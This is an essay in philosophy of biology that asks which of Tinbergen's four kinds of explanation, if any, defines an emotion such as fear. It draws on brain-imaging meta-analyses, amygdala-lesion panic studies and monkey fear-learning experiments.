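# Proximate and ultimate explanations of emotion, and which of them fixes what an emotion is

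## Four ways to explain an emotion, and how explaining differs from defining

Emotions such as fear, anger and disgust are states that alter what a person or an animal feels, attends to and prepares to do. Biologists and psychologists explain them in two broad ways. A proximate explanation describes how the emotion works in the body now, or how it developed within one individual's life. An ultimate explanation describes what the emotion contributes to survival and reproduction, or how it evolved. For example, the proximate explanation of fear of a predator involves nerves, hormones and learning. The ultimate explanation is that, over many generations, animals that fled in time left more young.

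These explanations are compatible, and a full account of fear needs all of them. It is less clear whether any of them also determines what fear is. An octopus probably lacks fear if fear is a certain kind of activity in a certain kind of brain, but may well have it if fear is whatever state gets an animal away from danger. If a state counts as fear only once its owner has learned the right concepts, a newborn baby has no fear. If fear is something that mammals inherited from a common ancestor, nothing outside that lineage can have it, however similar its behaviour. The choice of definition therefore determines which creatures have emotions, and the same question has recently arisen for AI systems trained on human writing.

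### Why the warbler flew south

The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr gave the distinction between proximate and ultimate causes its standard form in *Cause and Effect in Biology* (1961). He asked why the warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire started migrating south on the night of 25 August, and listed four causes that he considered equally legitimate. Two were proximate causes. A cold air mass had passed over that day, and the bird was already ready to leave because the days had shortened below a certain length. The other two were ultimate causes. Warblers have a genetic constitution, acquired over the history of the species, that makes them respond to such cues, while the screech owl nesting next door lacks it and stays all year. A bird that eats insects would also starve in a New Hampshire winter.

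Taborsky (2014), in *Tribute to Tinbergen*, traces the distinction to a 1938 essay by J. R. Baker on breeding seasons. Mayr later promoted it because he thought it would end many pointless arguments, including one he found in the writings of Jacques Loeb. Earlier writers had explained the growth of a tadpole's legs as an adaptation to life on land. Loeb replied with Gudernatsch's finding that even the youngest tadpole, which cannot live on land, will grow legs if fed thyroid gland. Both claims are true. Gudernatsch had found something that triggers the growth, which is not evidence against a claim about what legs are good for.

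### Tinbergen's four questions

Two years after the warbler example, Niko Tinbergen published a paper on the aims and methods of ethology, the biological study of behaviour. Julian Huxley had named causation, survival value and evolution as three major problems of biology. Tinbergen added the development of the individual, or ontogeny, and asked for equal attention to all four. According to Taborsky, ethologists at the time worked mainly on causation and did not think survival value could be studied by serious experiment. Tinbergen disagreed, and pointed to his own experiments on gulls, which remove broken eggshells from their nests.

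The four problems are now usually called mechanism, development, adaptive value and phylogeny (the line of ancestors through which a trait evolved). Nesse (2019), in *Tinbergen's four questions*, arranges them in a two-by-two table. The rows separate proximate from ultimate explanations, though he labels the lower row "evolutionary", a word Mayr later preferred. The columns separate explanations of a trait as a single form from explanations of it as a sequence of changes.

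| | A single form | A sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Proximate | Mechanism: what is the structure of the trait? | Development: how does the trait develop in individuals? |
| Ultimate | Adaptive value: how have variations in the trait influenced fitness? | Phylogeny: what is the evolutionary history of the trait? |

"Fitness" here means success in leaving offspring. We can apply the four questions to an emotion using the example of a rabbit that sees a fox at the edge of a field, freezes, and then bolts.

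An answer about mechanism starts with the fox's image on the rabbit's retina and ends with the rabbit's muscles. The steps between involve the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain that helps detect threats. Its outputs reach the hypothalamus and the brainstem, which speed up the heart, release stress hormones and make the body freeze or run. A good answer would also cover the switch from freezing to flight as the fox comes closer. If the rabbit feels anything, the answer should also include whatever produces the feeling.

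Development concerns how this particular rabbit came to react to foxes. Mayr described two ways an animal can come to have such a reaction, though his examples are about companionship rather than danger. A young cowbird raised in the nest of another species seeks out other cowbirds as soon as it is independent, even if it has never seen one, because it inherits the pattern itself. A gosling inherits only a readiness to acquire a pattern, and it accepts as its parent the first moving thing it can follow. Fear of predators could develop in either way. An animal might react to a fox-like shape from birth, or it might learn to do so from a narrow escape or from the alarm of its companions.

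Bolting is adaptive when it lets a rabbit survive to breed, and Mayr said that reacting instantly and correctly to a potential enemy raises fitness. But bolting also uses energy and takes time from feeding, and a rabbit that fled from every moving leaf would starve. An explanation of the reaction's adaptive value therefore has to compare variants, such as jumpier and calmer rabbits, in a particular place with a particular number of foxes.

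The last kind of explanation, phylogeny, traces the reaction through the rabbit's ancestors. Other mammals have an amygdala with broadly similar connections, which suggests that their common ancestor had one too, long before there were rabbits or foxes. A phylogenetic explanation would identify which parts of the reaction are that old, which evolved later in the rabbit's own line, and in what order.

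### What "ultimate" runs together

Mayr noted that "why" can mean either "how come?" or "what for?", and he wrote that the evolutionist has the historical "how come?" in mind. But his two ultimate causes of the warbler's migration answer one question each. The bird's genetic constitution explains where the tendency to migrate came from, and the threat of winter starvation explains what migration is good for.

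Haig (2013), in *Proximate and ultimate causes*, attributed the trouble to the use of one pair of terms for two distinctions, one between immediate and historical causes and the other between mechanism and adaptive function. Mayr stressed the first, while many of the biologists who adopted his terms use them for the second. The distinctions are not equivalent, since a trait that spread through a population by genetic drift (chance changes in how common a gene is) has an evolutionary history but may have no adaptive function. Brown (2020), in *Proximate Versus Ultimate Causation and Evo-Devo*, describes a different distinction, between causes that act within an individual and statistical causes that act on whole populations.

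Researchers have disputed for some fifteen years whether biologists should keep the distinction between proximate and ultimate explanations. Laland, Sterelny and colleagues (2011), in *Cause and effect in biology revisited*, argued that Mayr's account has had bad effects as well as good ones, and linked it to continuing disputes over cooperation and the role of development in evolution. In one of their examples, a peahen's preference for showy tails is a proximate cause of her choice of mate, and over generations the same preference is a source of selection on peacocks' tails. If they are right, events within individual lives can also be part of an evolutionary explanation, and it is a mistake to classify development as proximate and then ignore it. Scott-Phillips, Dickins and West (2011), in *Evolutionary theory and the ultimate-proximate distinction in the human behavioral sciences*, had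 nearly the opposite worry, that people who study human behaviour confuse the two kinds of explanation and waste effort as a result.

People often punish cheats and take satisfaction in it, and the two sides disagree about whether this satisfaction can be part of an ultimate explanation of cooperation. West and colleagues objected that it cannot be the ultimate explanation, because one still has to say why evolution produced minds that enjoy punishing. Laland, Odling-Smee and colleagues (2013), in *More on how and why*, answered that it may be part of one, because institutions that reward cooperators and punish cheats change which people do well, and so select for the tendencies that sustain those institutions.

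The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Laland and colleagues accept Haig's advice to give up the term "ultimate causation", and point out that two published defences of it disagree on whether a trait that spread by drift has an ultimate explanation. But they call the distinctions between mechanism, function and evolutionary history vital. *Ultimate and proximate explanations of strong reciprocity* (2017), a study of the dispute over cooperation, likewise finds that both camps agree the two kinds of explanation should not be confused. The dispute is over the word "ultimate", and over whether causes run only from evolution to the individual. It leaves Tinbergen's four questions largely intact, and "ultimate" does little harm as a label for two of them as long as nobody treats an answer about function as an answer about evolutionary history.

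"Survival value" is also ambiguous, since it can mean that a trait is useful now or that it exists because it was useful in the past. In a passage that Ben‐Dor and Barkai (2026) revisit in *Through Time and Across Traits*, Tinbergen wrote that an experiment on survival value can show that selection keeps a species from departing from its present state. He called the further conclusion that the same pressure produced the trait "speculative, however probable it often is". That conclusion is safer if the environment has stayed much the same for a long time. If the environment has changed, past and present value can differ a good deal, as with feathers, which kept animals warm before they were used for flight.

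What fear does for an animal now can also differ from why it evolved. If rabbits are moved to an island without foxes, bolting no longer protects them from anything, but the reason selection favoured it in their ancestors has not changed. A deer that shies away from a road avoids being hit by cars, a benefit its ancestors could not have had before cars existed.

Even careful authors differ in how they classify a behaviour's original and current functions. Nesse puts adaptive value in the column for a single form, but he asks how variations *have influenced* fitness, which includes past effects. *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* assigns the original function of a behaviour to phylogeny and uses "function" only for what the behaviour does now. Anyone who holds that fear is for escaping danger should say whether they mean its original function or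 its current one.

### Saying what a thing is

Someone could answer all four questions about the rabbit and still not know whether an octopus feels fear. Research on human emotion has a similar problem. *Basic Emotions or Constructed Emotions* (2023) uses Tinbergen's questions to sort the work behind two rival theories. According to basic emotion theory, a small set of distinct emotions evolved as separate response patterns. According to the theory of constructed emotion, the brain makes each emotion from learned concepts and the regulation of the body. The hope was that evolution would connect the two theories, but the review found even this difficult. It stresses how much depends on clearly defining whichever aspect of emotion is under study.

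Medicine shows how explaining a thing can differ from defining it. Nesse uses the example of fever. A full explanation of fever answers all four questions: what mechanisms detect infection and raise body temperature, how they develop, what advantage fever gives, and how it evolved. But a doctor needs only the mechanism to tell whether a hot patient has a fever or heatstroke. In a fever the body has raised its own target temperature, whereas in heatstroke it has failed to shed heat.

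A thing can be defined by its individual history, its function or its ancestry, as well as by its mechanism. A mark on the skin is a scar only if a wound healed there, so a perfect copy in make-up is not a scar. Camouflage is any colouring that hides an animal, whatever the pigment. Birds are defined by their ancestry, so a creature from another planet with feathers, a beak and a song would not be a bird. All four kinds of answer explain fear, but that doesn't show which of them, if any, defines it.

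Whether an animal "really" has fear is more than a question about words, because people who ask it usually want to know what else to expect of the animal. A useful concept here is the natural kind, a category whose members share enough underlying causes that findings about some of them extend reliably to the rest. Mayr gives an example, although he does not use the term. Once he has identified a fly as *Drosophila melanogaster* from its bristles and the proportions of its face and eye, he can predict many other features of its structure and behaviour without looking. The animals in his garden that August are also a category, but knowing about one of them tells him almost nothing about the others. If fear is a natural kind that includes both rats and people, an experiment on frightened rats is evidence about frightened people. Otherwise, using the same word for both may lead us to expect similarities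 that do not exist.

Two species can have similar traits for two reasons, and Tinbergen recommended comparing many species to tell which applies. Traits are homologous if both species inherited them from a common ancestor. A human arm and a whale's flipper are homologous and contain the same set of bones, though people throw with one and whales steer with the other. Traits are analogous if they arose separately but do the same job, like the wings of birds and butterflies. Someone who knows the bones in an arm can make a fair guess at those in a flipper, because homologous traits share an inherited structure. Knowing a bird's wing helps less with a butterfly's. One can guess that it will be light and broad, because flight requires it, but not what it is made of.

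"Function" also has two senses. The causal-role function of a part is what it does within a larger system now, regardless of its history. An artificial heart has the causal-role function of pumping blood, although it did not evolve. The selected-effect function of a trait is the past effect that led selection to favour it, and that explains why the trait exists. A heart too diseased to pump still has pumping as its selected-effect function, since hearts exist only because earlier hearts pumped. We can therefore call the diseased heart defective and not merely different.

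These two senses of function correspond closely, though not exactly, to the two meanings of survival value. The reason a trait was selected in the past is the same thing as its selected-effect function. Its present survival value is one causal role among many, the role it plays in helping an animal survive and breed. Other causal roles have nothing to do with survival. For example, the fear that a horror film arouses helps to sell tickets.

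### Changing one answer at a time

To look for the answer that defines an emotion, we can start with an undisputed case of fear, such as the rabbit and the fox, and change one of the four answers while holding the other three fixed. If the rabbit is no longer afraid, the changed answer is a good candidate for part of what fear is. If the rabbit is still afraid, that answer may explain fear, but fear does not seem to depend on it.

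The mechanism would differ in a descendant of today's rabbits in which quite different circuits had gradually replaced the present ones, while the learning, the benefit and the line of descent stayed the same. Development would differ between a rabbit that had to learn about foxes and one that reacted to them from birth. As for adaptive value, the island without foxes changes present usefulness but not the selected-effect function, so a complete comparison would need another case in which the selected effect differs. Phylogeny would differ in an animal from a separate line of descent that had the rabbit's circuits, its way of learning and its need to escape.

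This is a method of comparison, and no experiment has established that it finds the right answer. The most awkward objection comes from Taborsky, who denies that the four questions can be meaningfully separated. Development has its own mechanisms, affects fitness, and evolves. Survival value helps drive evolution, so it is hardly an alternative to it. Tinbergen himself called his classification "pragmatic rather than logical". The anthropologist Melvin Konner, in a 2021 proposal whose abstract The Evolution and Medicine Review reprints, moves development from the proximate group to a class of "intermediate" causes between proximate and ultimate ones.

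An animal with different ancestors will nearly always have different circuits too, so real species differ in two or three of the four explanations at once. Cases that differ in only one are mostly imaginary. They are useful for showing what a definition commits its holder to, but they are poor evidence about what could exist.

The result also depends on how finely one describes the answers. No two rabbits have the same brain, cell for cell, but a rabbit and a crab share a mechanism if it is described only as "something detects a threat and sets off an escape". Whoever makes the comparison has to choose the level of detail beforehand, or they can get whatever verdict they like. The verdict also should not rest only on whether the word "fear" still sounds right. As with any natural kind, it is better to ask whether findings about one animal carry over to the other, for example whether the same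 drug would calm both, or whether the same training would wear down the reaction in both. This test assumes that we can recognise the first case as fear before we have explained it, and one line of argument holds that we always must.

Changing one answer at a time has a further limit. Fear might survive a change in any one answer but not in several, just as a four-legged stool may stay up when any one leg is removed, even though the legs hold it up. If so, we would learn little from judging that fear survives each single change, and it would be more useful to change two answers together.

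## Defining an emotion by how it works and how it develops

If fear can be defined by its mechanism, as fever can, then frightened people must share some internal feature that angry or disgusted people lack. Basic emotion theorists expect to find such a feature. Supporters of the theory of constructed emotion expect that nobody will, because they explain differently how an event leads to an emotional response.

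### From the event to the response

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Emotion* sets out a rough outline that most theories share. Someone perceives an event and evaluates it, and the evaluation triggers changes in the body. The evaluation distinguishes an emotion from a reflex such as blinking. When two people lose the same job, one may respond with anger and the other with joy because they evaluate the loss differently.

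Paul Ekman developed his version of basic emotion theory from studies of facial expression. In his account, each basic emotion has an "affect program", a ready-made routine for dealing with one kind of situation. When someone judges a situation to be dangerous, the fear program changes their facial expression, heart rate, readiness to move, memories and expectations. Ekman concluded that every basic emotion must have its own pattern of activity in the central nervous system, since nothing else could organise so many changes at once.

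Jaak Panksepp worked mainly with rodents and looked for emotions in circuits deep in the mammalian brain. He named these circuits in capitals, such as FEAR, SEEKING and PANIC. PANIC was his term for the distress of an animal separated from its companions, and *Basic Emotions or Constructed Emotions* reviews his evidence for it. Stimulating certain areas below the cortex makes animals give separation cries, and some drugs soothe or worsen the distress in several species. People who feel sad also show activity along similar pathways. In both Ekman's and Panksepp's versions, learning and culture can change what frightens a person and how they handle it, but the core of the response stays the same. Theorists in this tradition disagree about how many basic emotions there are, though most accept at least happiness, sadness, fear, anger and disgust.

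Lisa Feldman Barrett, who proposed the theory of constructed emotion in 2006, starts from the view that the brain's main job is to regulate the body, which requires it to keep track of the heart, lungs, gut and other organs. People experience the result as core affect, a feeling that is more or less pleasant and more or less agitated. Core affect is not yet an emotion. According to *The brain basis of emotion* (Lindquist, Wager and colleagues, 2012), the brain then uses memories of earlier situations to predict what is causing the sensations, and corrects the prediction against what the senses deliver. In this way, a man with a pounding heart may come to feel that he is ill or that he is afraid. He doesn't notice any reasoning, just as he doesn't notice turning sounds into words when somebody speaks. In this theory, emotion words help a learner to group cases of an emotion such as fear, which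 are thought to have few physical features in common.

The two theories therefore disagree about whether the rabbit bolting from the fox has fear. Panksepp holds that it does, because its FEAR circuit is active and much like ours. Barrett accepts that most animals have some form of affect and can form some concepts. But she thinks emotion concepts are organised around goals, and she has seen no convincing evidence that animals form concepts of that kind. In her view, the rabbit may feel awful without being afraid in the way a person is.

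### Looking for fear in brain scans

Brain imaging seemed a good way to decide between the theories, but individual studies were small, often with ten or fifteen participants, and few compared several emotions. *Neuroimaging Support for Discrete Neural Correlates of Basic Emotions* (Vytal and Hamann, 2010) therefore pooled 83 studies from 1993 to 2008. All covered the whole brain, used healthy participants, and compared at least one of five emotions with a baseline, for example happy faces with neutral ones.

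Each study reported the coordinates of the points where activity peaked. Vytal and Hamann treated every peak as the centre of a small blurred spot, about 10 millimetres wide at half its maximum intensity, and added up the spots for each emotion. They then compared the resulting map with 5,000 maps in which the same number of peaks were placed at random in the brain. They counted a cluster wherever the real peaks were more concentrated than the random ones. To compare two emotions, they subtracted one map from the other and tested the difference in a similar way.

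| Emotion | Clusters | Location of the largest cluster | Its size (mm³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 9 | Right superior temporal gyrus | 4,880 |
| Sadness | 35 | Left medial frontal gyrus | 3,120 |
| Anger | 13 | Left inferior frontal gyrus | 2,408 |
| Fear | 11 | Left amygdala | 5,616 |
| Disgust | 16 | Right insula and inferior frontal gyrus | 14,208 |

In all ten pairs of emotions, each emotion had places in the brain where its peaks clustered more densely than the other's. An earlier meta-analysis, which divided the brain into only eight sectors, had failed to distinguish happiness from sadness. Vytal and Hamann distinguished them by applying their finer method to the same studies. They concluded that basic emotions have consistent and distinguishable correlates in the brain, as Ekman had predicted.

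Two years later Lindquist, Barrett and colleagues summarised about fifteen years of imaging research and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested the most popular pairings of emotions with brain regions: fear with the amygdala, disgust with the insula (a fold of cortex that registers the state of the body), anger with the orbitofrontal cortex, and sadness with the anterior cingulate cortex. To support such a pairing, a region has to be reliably active when people have that emotion and inactive, or much less active, when they have others. They found little evidence that any emotion has a region that meets both conditions. The same interacting regions took part in many emotions and in non-emotional mental tasks. Loaiza (2022), in *Non-Human Animal Emotions*, gives two of their examples. The amygdala also responds to things that merely stand out, and the front part of the insula has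 a role in general bodily awareness and in digestion.

The two results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. Adult men and women differ in average height, but the two groups overlap so much that we can't reliably tell a person's sex from height alone. Emotions could differ in the brain in the same way. Vytal and Hamann's maps show amygdala clusters for disgust and anger as well as fear, although those for fear are much larger. So even if we accept all their results, we can't infer from an active amygdala that somebody is afraid.

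Their pooled maps also combine studies of people expressing, perceiving, interpreting or feeling an emotion, because they wanted to find a core common to all of these. Many of the studies only showed people photographs of faces, and looking at a frightened person is not the same as being frightened. The amygdala clusters for fear also appeared when they analysed only the studies of faces, so it is hard to know how much of the result concerns fear and how much concerns recognising it. Different studies may also have contributed different clusters, so we cannot infer that a typical frightened person shows all eleven.

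However, Lindquist and colleagues' finding is mainly evidence against each emotion having its own brain region, and basic emotion researchers have largely stopped looking for such regions. It is weaker evidence against circuits that run through several regions. Scanners also measure activity in blocks of tissue that each contain many neurons, so separate circuits for fear and disgust could be intermixed in the amygdala and look the same on the map.

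Researchers have also found no pattern of heart rate, sweating and other bodily responses that marks anger in general, though they have found patterns for narrower types, such as anger in self-defence. We can't rule out that better methods will reveal a brain signature of fear. But at present no one can define human fear by such a signature, let alone use it to decide whether an octopus is afraid.

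### Panic without an amygdala

Scans show which parts of the brain are active during an emotion, and brain damage can show which parts are necessary for it. The best-known patient in this field, a woman called SM, has extensive damage to the amygdala on both sides of her brain from Urbach-Wiethe disease. *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal threats* (University of Iowa, 2013) describes how researchers at the university exposed her over the years to snakes, spiders, horror films and a haunted house without frightening her. She was not afraid even when somebody held her up at knifepoint. Her lack of fear in these situations is what we would expect if fear were activity in the amygdala.

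Justin Feinstein and his colleagues then asked SM and two other women with similar damage to take one deep breath of air containing 35 per cent carbon dioxide, which makes some healthy people panic for up to a minute. All three gasped, their hearts raced, and they tried to tear off their masks. They said afterwards that the sensations were completely new, and described them as panic. Only three of twelve healthy participants panicked. But many of the healthy participants had begun to sweat just before they inhaled, whereas the patients had shown no fear beforehand.

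The researchers suggested that a healthy amygdala may hold panic back. This is possible, but three patients is a very small sample. Six of the fifteen people in the experiment panicked, and a random choice of six would include all three patients about once in 23 tries. A follow-up gives the idea no further support. In *Panic Anxiety in Humans with Bilateral Amygdala Lesions*, Khalsa, Feinstein and colleagues (2016) retested two of the patients, identical twins. This time they injected isoproterenol, a drug similar to adrenaline that makes the heart pound and the breath feel short, and compared it with salt water without telling the twins which was which. Both twins became anxious on the drug, but only one had a full panic attack, as did four of fifteen healthy women. The twin who did not panic reported no shortness of breath, which suggests that this kind of panic depends on noticing what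 one's body is doing.

People can therefore panic without a working amygdala. But we don't know that SM's mechanism for panic has changed, so she may not give us the comparison we wanted, in which the mechanism changes and the emotion stays the same. The researchers think that the brainstem, the insula or the diencephalon (which includes the hypothalamus) may detect signs of suffocation, and these regions may also do this in healthy people who breathe carbon dioxide. If so, SM has the ordinary mechanism for panic and has lost a different one, for dangers outside the body.

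Someone who defines emotions strictly by mechanism could then answer that fear of a snake and panic at suffocation are two emotions, and that we were wrong to use one word for both. SM's case gives this view some support. Years of observing her with snakes and spiders gave no hint of how she would react to the gas, so findings about one kind of fear did not carry over to the other. But both make people want to escape, and people describe both as terror. Whether these similarities are enough to make them one emotion depends on what we want to use the category for.

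The theory of constructed emotion explains SM's case differently. In a report, the British Psychological Society asked whether the patients really felt fear as the rest of us do, and noted that SM uses words for fear and anxiety appropriately in conversation. If emotions are made from bodily sensations and concepts, she already had the concepts and needed only the sensations, which the gas supplied. A basic emotion theorist can also explain the result by including more of the brain in the fear circuit. Her case refutes only the simplest definition, that to be afraid is to have an active amygdala.

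### From circuits to causal roles

One response to this variation is to stop identifying fear with a particular part of the brain. A functionalist defines a mental state by its causal role, meaning what causes it, what it causes, and how it interacts with other states. In Loaiza's sketch of fear, the animal perceives an event as dangerous, considers different ways to react, chooses between them based on what it has learned, and then flees or fights. This still defines fear by its mechanism, but it specifies only how the parts interact and leaves open what they are made of.

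Ralph Adolphs and Daniel Andler defended the best-known version of this view for emotions in 2018. They treat an emotion as a functional state that need not come with conscious feeling. Adolphs had already listed some properties he expects such a state to have. For example, it varies in intensity and can outlast the event that caused it, as when a rabbit stays tense after the fox has gone. It coordinates changes in the body with changes in behaviour, and it can interrupt whatever the animal was doing. The list includes no brain region, so neither the imaging results nor SM's panic is a problem for this view.

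Barrett replied to Adolphs in *Functionalism Cannot Save the Classical View of Emotion* (2017), arguing that his position repeated history. A century earlier, she said, scientists had failed to find the physical basis of emotions such as anger and fear, and had redefined them as functional states to save the old categories. Some of her criticisms concern functions as evolved purposes, but several apply equally to a definition by causal role.

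Barrett's main objection is that scientists stipulate such definitions and then think they have discovered them. A researcher gives a rat an electric shock, the rat freezes, and the researcher looks for the circuits that control freezing. The result is evidence about fear only if we have already decided that shocks cause fear and that fear causes freezing. It is also unclear which function to stipulate. People freeze in fear, but they also run, scream, hide, attack and even laugh, and different circuits control different actions. Anger has at least as many uses, from overcoming an obstacle to winning a competition. So the researcher has to choose one function, and Barrett thinks the choice depends on the researcher's interests.

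She also doubts that Adolphs's properties are unique to emotion. Any brain state can persist, and any strong, unexpected sensation may interrupt what an animal is doing. Hunger and pain have most of the properties on the list.

The objection about stipulation is weaker than it looks, because every investigation has to start with some way of picking out its subject. Chemists once identified acids by their sour taste and their effect on certain dyes, and only later discovered what acids have in common. A stipulated category can prove to be a good one if it leads to successful predictions. Barrett could answer that researchers have searched for over a century for what cases of fear have in common and failed to find it, and this seems to me the stronger part of her case. But that argument relies on evidence, which is hard to reconcile with her further claim that the classical view is impossible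 to refute. Her claim is more defensible if she means that evidence has counted against particular versions of the view, and that its defenders respond by moving to vaguer versions or to ever narrower types of emotion.

The point about hunger and pain is harder to answer. If features such as persistence and intensity do not distinguish fear from other urgent states, something else in its causal role must, and the obvious candidate is danger. On this view, fear is the state that danger causes and that prepares an animal to avoid harm. But danger cannot be defined by a list of stimuli, because what is dangerous depends on the animal: a hawk is dangerous to a rabbit but not to a cow. A functionalist can say that the animal has to represent the event as dangerous, but must then explain what makes a rabbit's inner state represent danger rather than large dark shapes overhead.

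### How closely to describe the mechanism

Defining an emotion by its causal role describes the mechanism more coarsely than defining it by its circuits, and it is not obvious how coarse the description should be. Philosophers sometimes call this the problem of grain. The four definitions of fear below are ordered from finest to coarsest, with some of their consequences.

| Fear is the state in which... | Has fear | Lacks fear |
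|---|---|---|
| the circuits typical of a frightened adult human are active, including those that produce the feeling | Most adults | Rats, and perhaps babies |
| an amygdala detects a threat and sets off a defence | Rabbits and rats too | Octopuses, and SM as she gasps for air |
| something evaluates an event as dangerous, weighs up responses and learns from the outcome | SM, and perhaps octopuses | Animals with nothing but fixed reflexes |
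| something detects harm and moves away from it | Bacteria that swim away from a poison | A frightened man who is unable to move |

The last definition is clearly too coarse. It includes bacteria, and it excludes a case that everybody would count as fear, because it mentions only one kind of response. The finest-grained definition is no better if we want to learn about human fear from animals, because it rules that out by definition. The serious candidates fall between these two, and the animals they classify differently are the ones people argue over.

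Loaiza asks how different two mechanisms that do the same job can be before we should say that they produce two emotions. Functionalists set no limit, as long as both mechanisms carry out the same abstract process. Their critics think this is too liberal, and some of them require the mechanisms to come from a common ancestor. Loaiza replies that this requirement would close off interesting research too early. Suppose an animal with a very different nervous system escapes quickly from whatever it perceives as dangerous. We have a reason to compare its mechanism with ours only because we already suspect that it is afraid, and if the mechanism turned out to be quite different, we would have discovered something about how fear can work.

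This is a good reason to start an inquiry with a coarse description, but a weaker reason to keep that description at the end. Astronomers could use "bright wandering light" to decide where to point their telescopes and still conclude that some of those lights were planets and others comets. Similarly, a biologist can suspect that an octopus is afraid, investigate, and conclude that it is in some other state.

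The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux draws a similar distinction within our own species. In his view, an animal or a person can have an active defensive circuit without any inner state of fear, and the circuit alone is not an emotion. Loaiza answers that if the feeling makes a difference we can describe functionally, a functionalist can add it to the definition, and if it makes none, science cannot study it. But even if a feeling had no effects of its own, researchers could still find out which brain states people are in when they report it, as they do with pain. The disagreement does show that people who say "fear" may be referring to different parts of the mechanism. One proposal is that basic emotion theory concerns the bodily response, while the theory of constructed emotion concerns the feeling.

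We could also choose the level of detail according to what we want to predict. A calming drug acts on particular receptors, so whether it will work in another species depends on fine chemical details. Panksepp's findings on drugs and separation distress are evidence that rats and people share many of these details. Someone designing a nature reserve needs to know only how close visitors can come before the animals flee, so a coarse description will cover birds, deer and crabs.

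I think this is the right way to choose, but it is a problem for anyone who hoped that mechanism would define fear. We decide which details of a rabbit's brain matter by considering what the mechanism does or what we want to know about it, and nothing in the brain itself determines this. A pharmacologist and a fisherman can then give different answers to "Does an octopus have fear?" without either being mistaken about the octopus.

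### Learning what to fear

Basic emotion theorists think that babies are born with the core of each basic emotion. Supporters of constructed emotion think that children must learn emotion concepts as they learn other abstract concepts, largely by hearing adults use the words. The evidence on babies is thin. According to *Basic Emotions or Constructed Emotions*, newborns gape at bitter tastes, and in one classic study they could distinguish happy, sad and surprised faces and copied them. Later studies of copying gave very mixed results, and a baby that copies a sad face is not necessarily sad. The review found no studies of infants that tested the theory of constructed emotion.

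Evidence from adults is mixed. When researchers asked people to sort photographs of faces into piles, Americans' piles matched the usual Western categories better than those of people from remote small-scale societies, as one would expect if people learn the categories from their culture. But in another study, American adults learned three emotion categories that have names in Japanese, Thai or German but not in English, and giving them the names as feedback did not help. Concepts may matter a great deal to emotion even if words matter less than Barrett has proposed.

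Researchers can control what an animal learns in an experiment, and the best-known experiments of this kind on fear are by Michael Cook and Susan Mineka. In 1989 they published work with laboratory-raised rhesus monkeys that were not afraid of snakes. Some watched videos of another monkey reacting with terror to a toy snake and calmly to artificial flowers. The rest watched videos edited so that the same monkey seemed terrified of the flowers and calm with the snake. The first group became afraid of snakes, but the second did not become afraid of flowers. Monkeys also learned to fear a toy crocodile but not a toy rabbit.

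The two groups had seen the same terrified behaviour, so the difference must have come from the objects. The flowers were probably not just harder to notice, because in later experiments monkeys learned to tell videos of flowers apart when they could earn food by it. This suggests that rhesus monkeys inherit a readiness to learn some fears and not others, much as Mayr's gosling inherits a readiness to follow something. Fear of snakes is then neither simply innate nor simply learned, since a monkey needs a lesson to acquire it, but the lesson works only because of this inherited readiness.

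People who have been blind from birth cannot have learned how to look proud or ashamed by watching others. In a 2008 study, Jessica Tracy and David Matsumoto examined photographs of judo competitors who had just won or lost a match at the 2004 Olympic or Paralympic Games. The athletes came from more than thirty countries. Some could see, some had lost their sight, and a small group had been blind from birth. Winners in all three groups tended to tilt their heads back, raise their arms and push out their chests, and those blind from birth also slumped their shoulders and narrowed their chests when they lost. The one clear exception was sighted athletes from individualistic cultures, mainly in North America and western Eurasia, who showed less of the shame display. Tracy and Matsumoto suggested that these athletes had learned to hide it.

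This is good evidence that people don't need to see the displays to produce them. It doesn't rule out every kind of learning, since a parent or coach can lift a blind child's arms after a victory or describe what winners do. The displays also don't establish which emotion an athlete feels, since one who raises his arms may be feeling relief.

The monkey experiments have a similar limit. Cook and Mineka's monkeys learned what to fear, but they presumably had some capacity for fear before they saw any video. Together, the two studies show how development can shape the causes and outward signs of an emotion, but they provide little evidence about how the state in between develops. The two theories disagree most about this part, which is also the hardest to observe in an animal that cannot talk.

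### Two routes to the same fear

Suppose one monkey learns to fear snakes from its mother in the forest, and another learns it from a video in a laboratory. Or suppose a woman fears dogs because one bit her, and her brother fears them because their parents kept warning him about them. Do the two members of each pair have the same emotion?

A basic emotion theorist would say that the sister and brother have the same emotion, as long as the same program or circuit is at work in both. Their different histories explain why dogs set it off. Functionalists will agree, since a causal role concerns what a state does now. In the theory of constructed emotion, the sister's fear draws on memories of a bite and the brother's on memories of warnings, so the ingredients differ. But no two episodes of fear have the same ingredients in this theory, even in one person. Barrett defines a concept as a collection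 of representations that are similar for some goal in some context. If the sister and brother both group their experiences around the goal of getting away from harm, they both have fear, even if their fears share no physical core.

So all three views allow two routes to lead to one emotion, which suggests that the route does not define the emotion. A more general argument also supports this. The routes may leave some lasting difference. For example, perhaps the fear that came from a bite is harder to unlearn, in which case we can expect the sister's treatment to take longer than her brother's. But that difference is now in her brain, and someone who knew enough about her present mechanism could predict the longer treatment without knowing about the bite. If the routes leave no difference, her history does not help us predict how she will behave. In practice a therapist will still ask about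 it, because learning about someone's past is much easier than inspecting their memories directly.

Some psychological categories depend on history. A diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder requires exposure to a traumatic event, so someone with the same symptoms but no such exposure has to receive another diagnosis. Grief, by contrast, depends on what a person believes, which is part of their present state. A woman who hears, falsely, that her husband has died will grieve just as she would if it were true. Fear seems to work the same way. A man with a false memory of a dog bite can be as frightened of dogs as one who was really bitten.

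The best case for defining fear by its development is that newborns have no fear because they have not yet learned the concept, but this is really a claim about mechanism. Supporters of the theory think that an adult's fear contains a concept, which is acquired by learning. If a baby were somehow born with all of an adult's concepts, it would have everything the theory requires, and I can't see how a supporter could deny that it was afraid. No such baby will ever exist, which is why development can be a reliable sign of who has fear without being part of what fear is.

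## Defining an emotion by what it is good for

A pharmacologist and a fisherman may care about different details of a rabbit's brain, but some of those details have mattered to rabbits because they helped earlier rabbits escape foxes. We could therefore define fear as whatever state does that job. Jealousy would be whatever state deals with a sexual rival, and disgust whatever keeps an animal away from poison and infection. Both sides of the dispute over brain circuits could accept such a definition. *Basic Emotions or Constructed Emotions* found that the two theories largely agree that an emotion provides the best reaction to a particular kind of situation.

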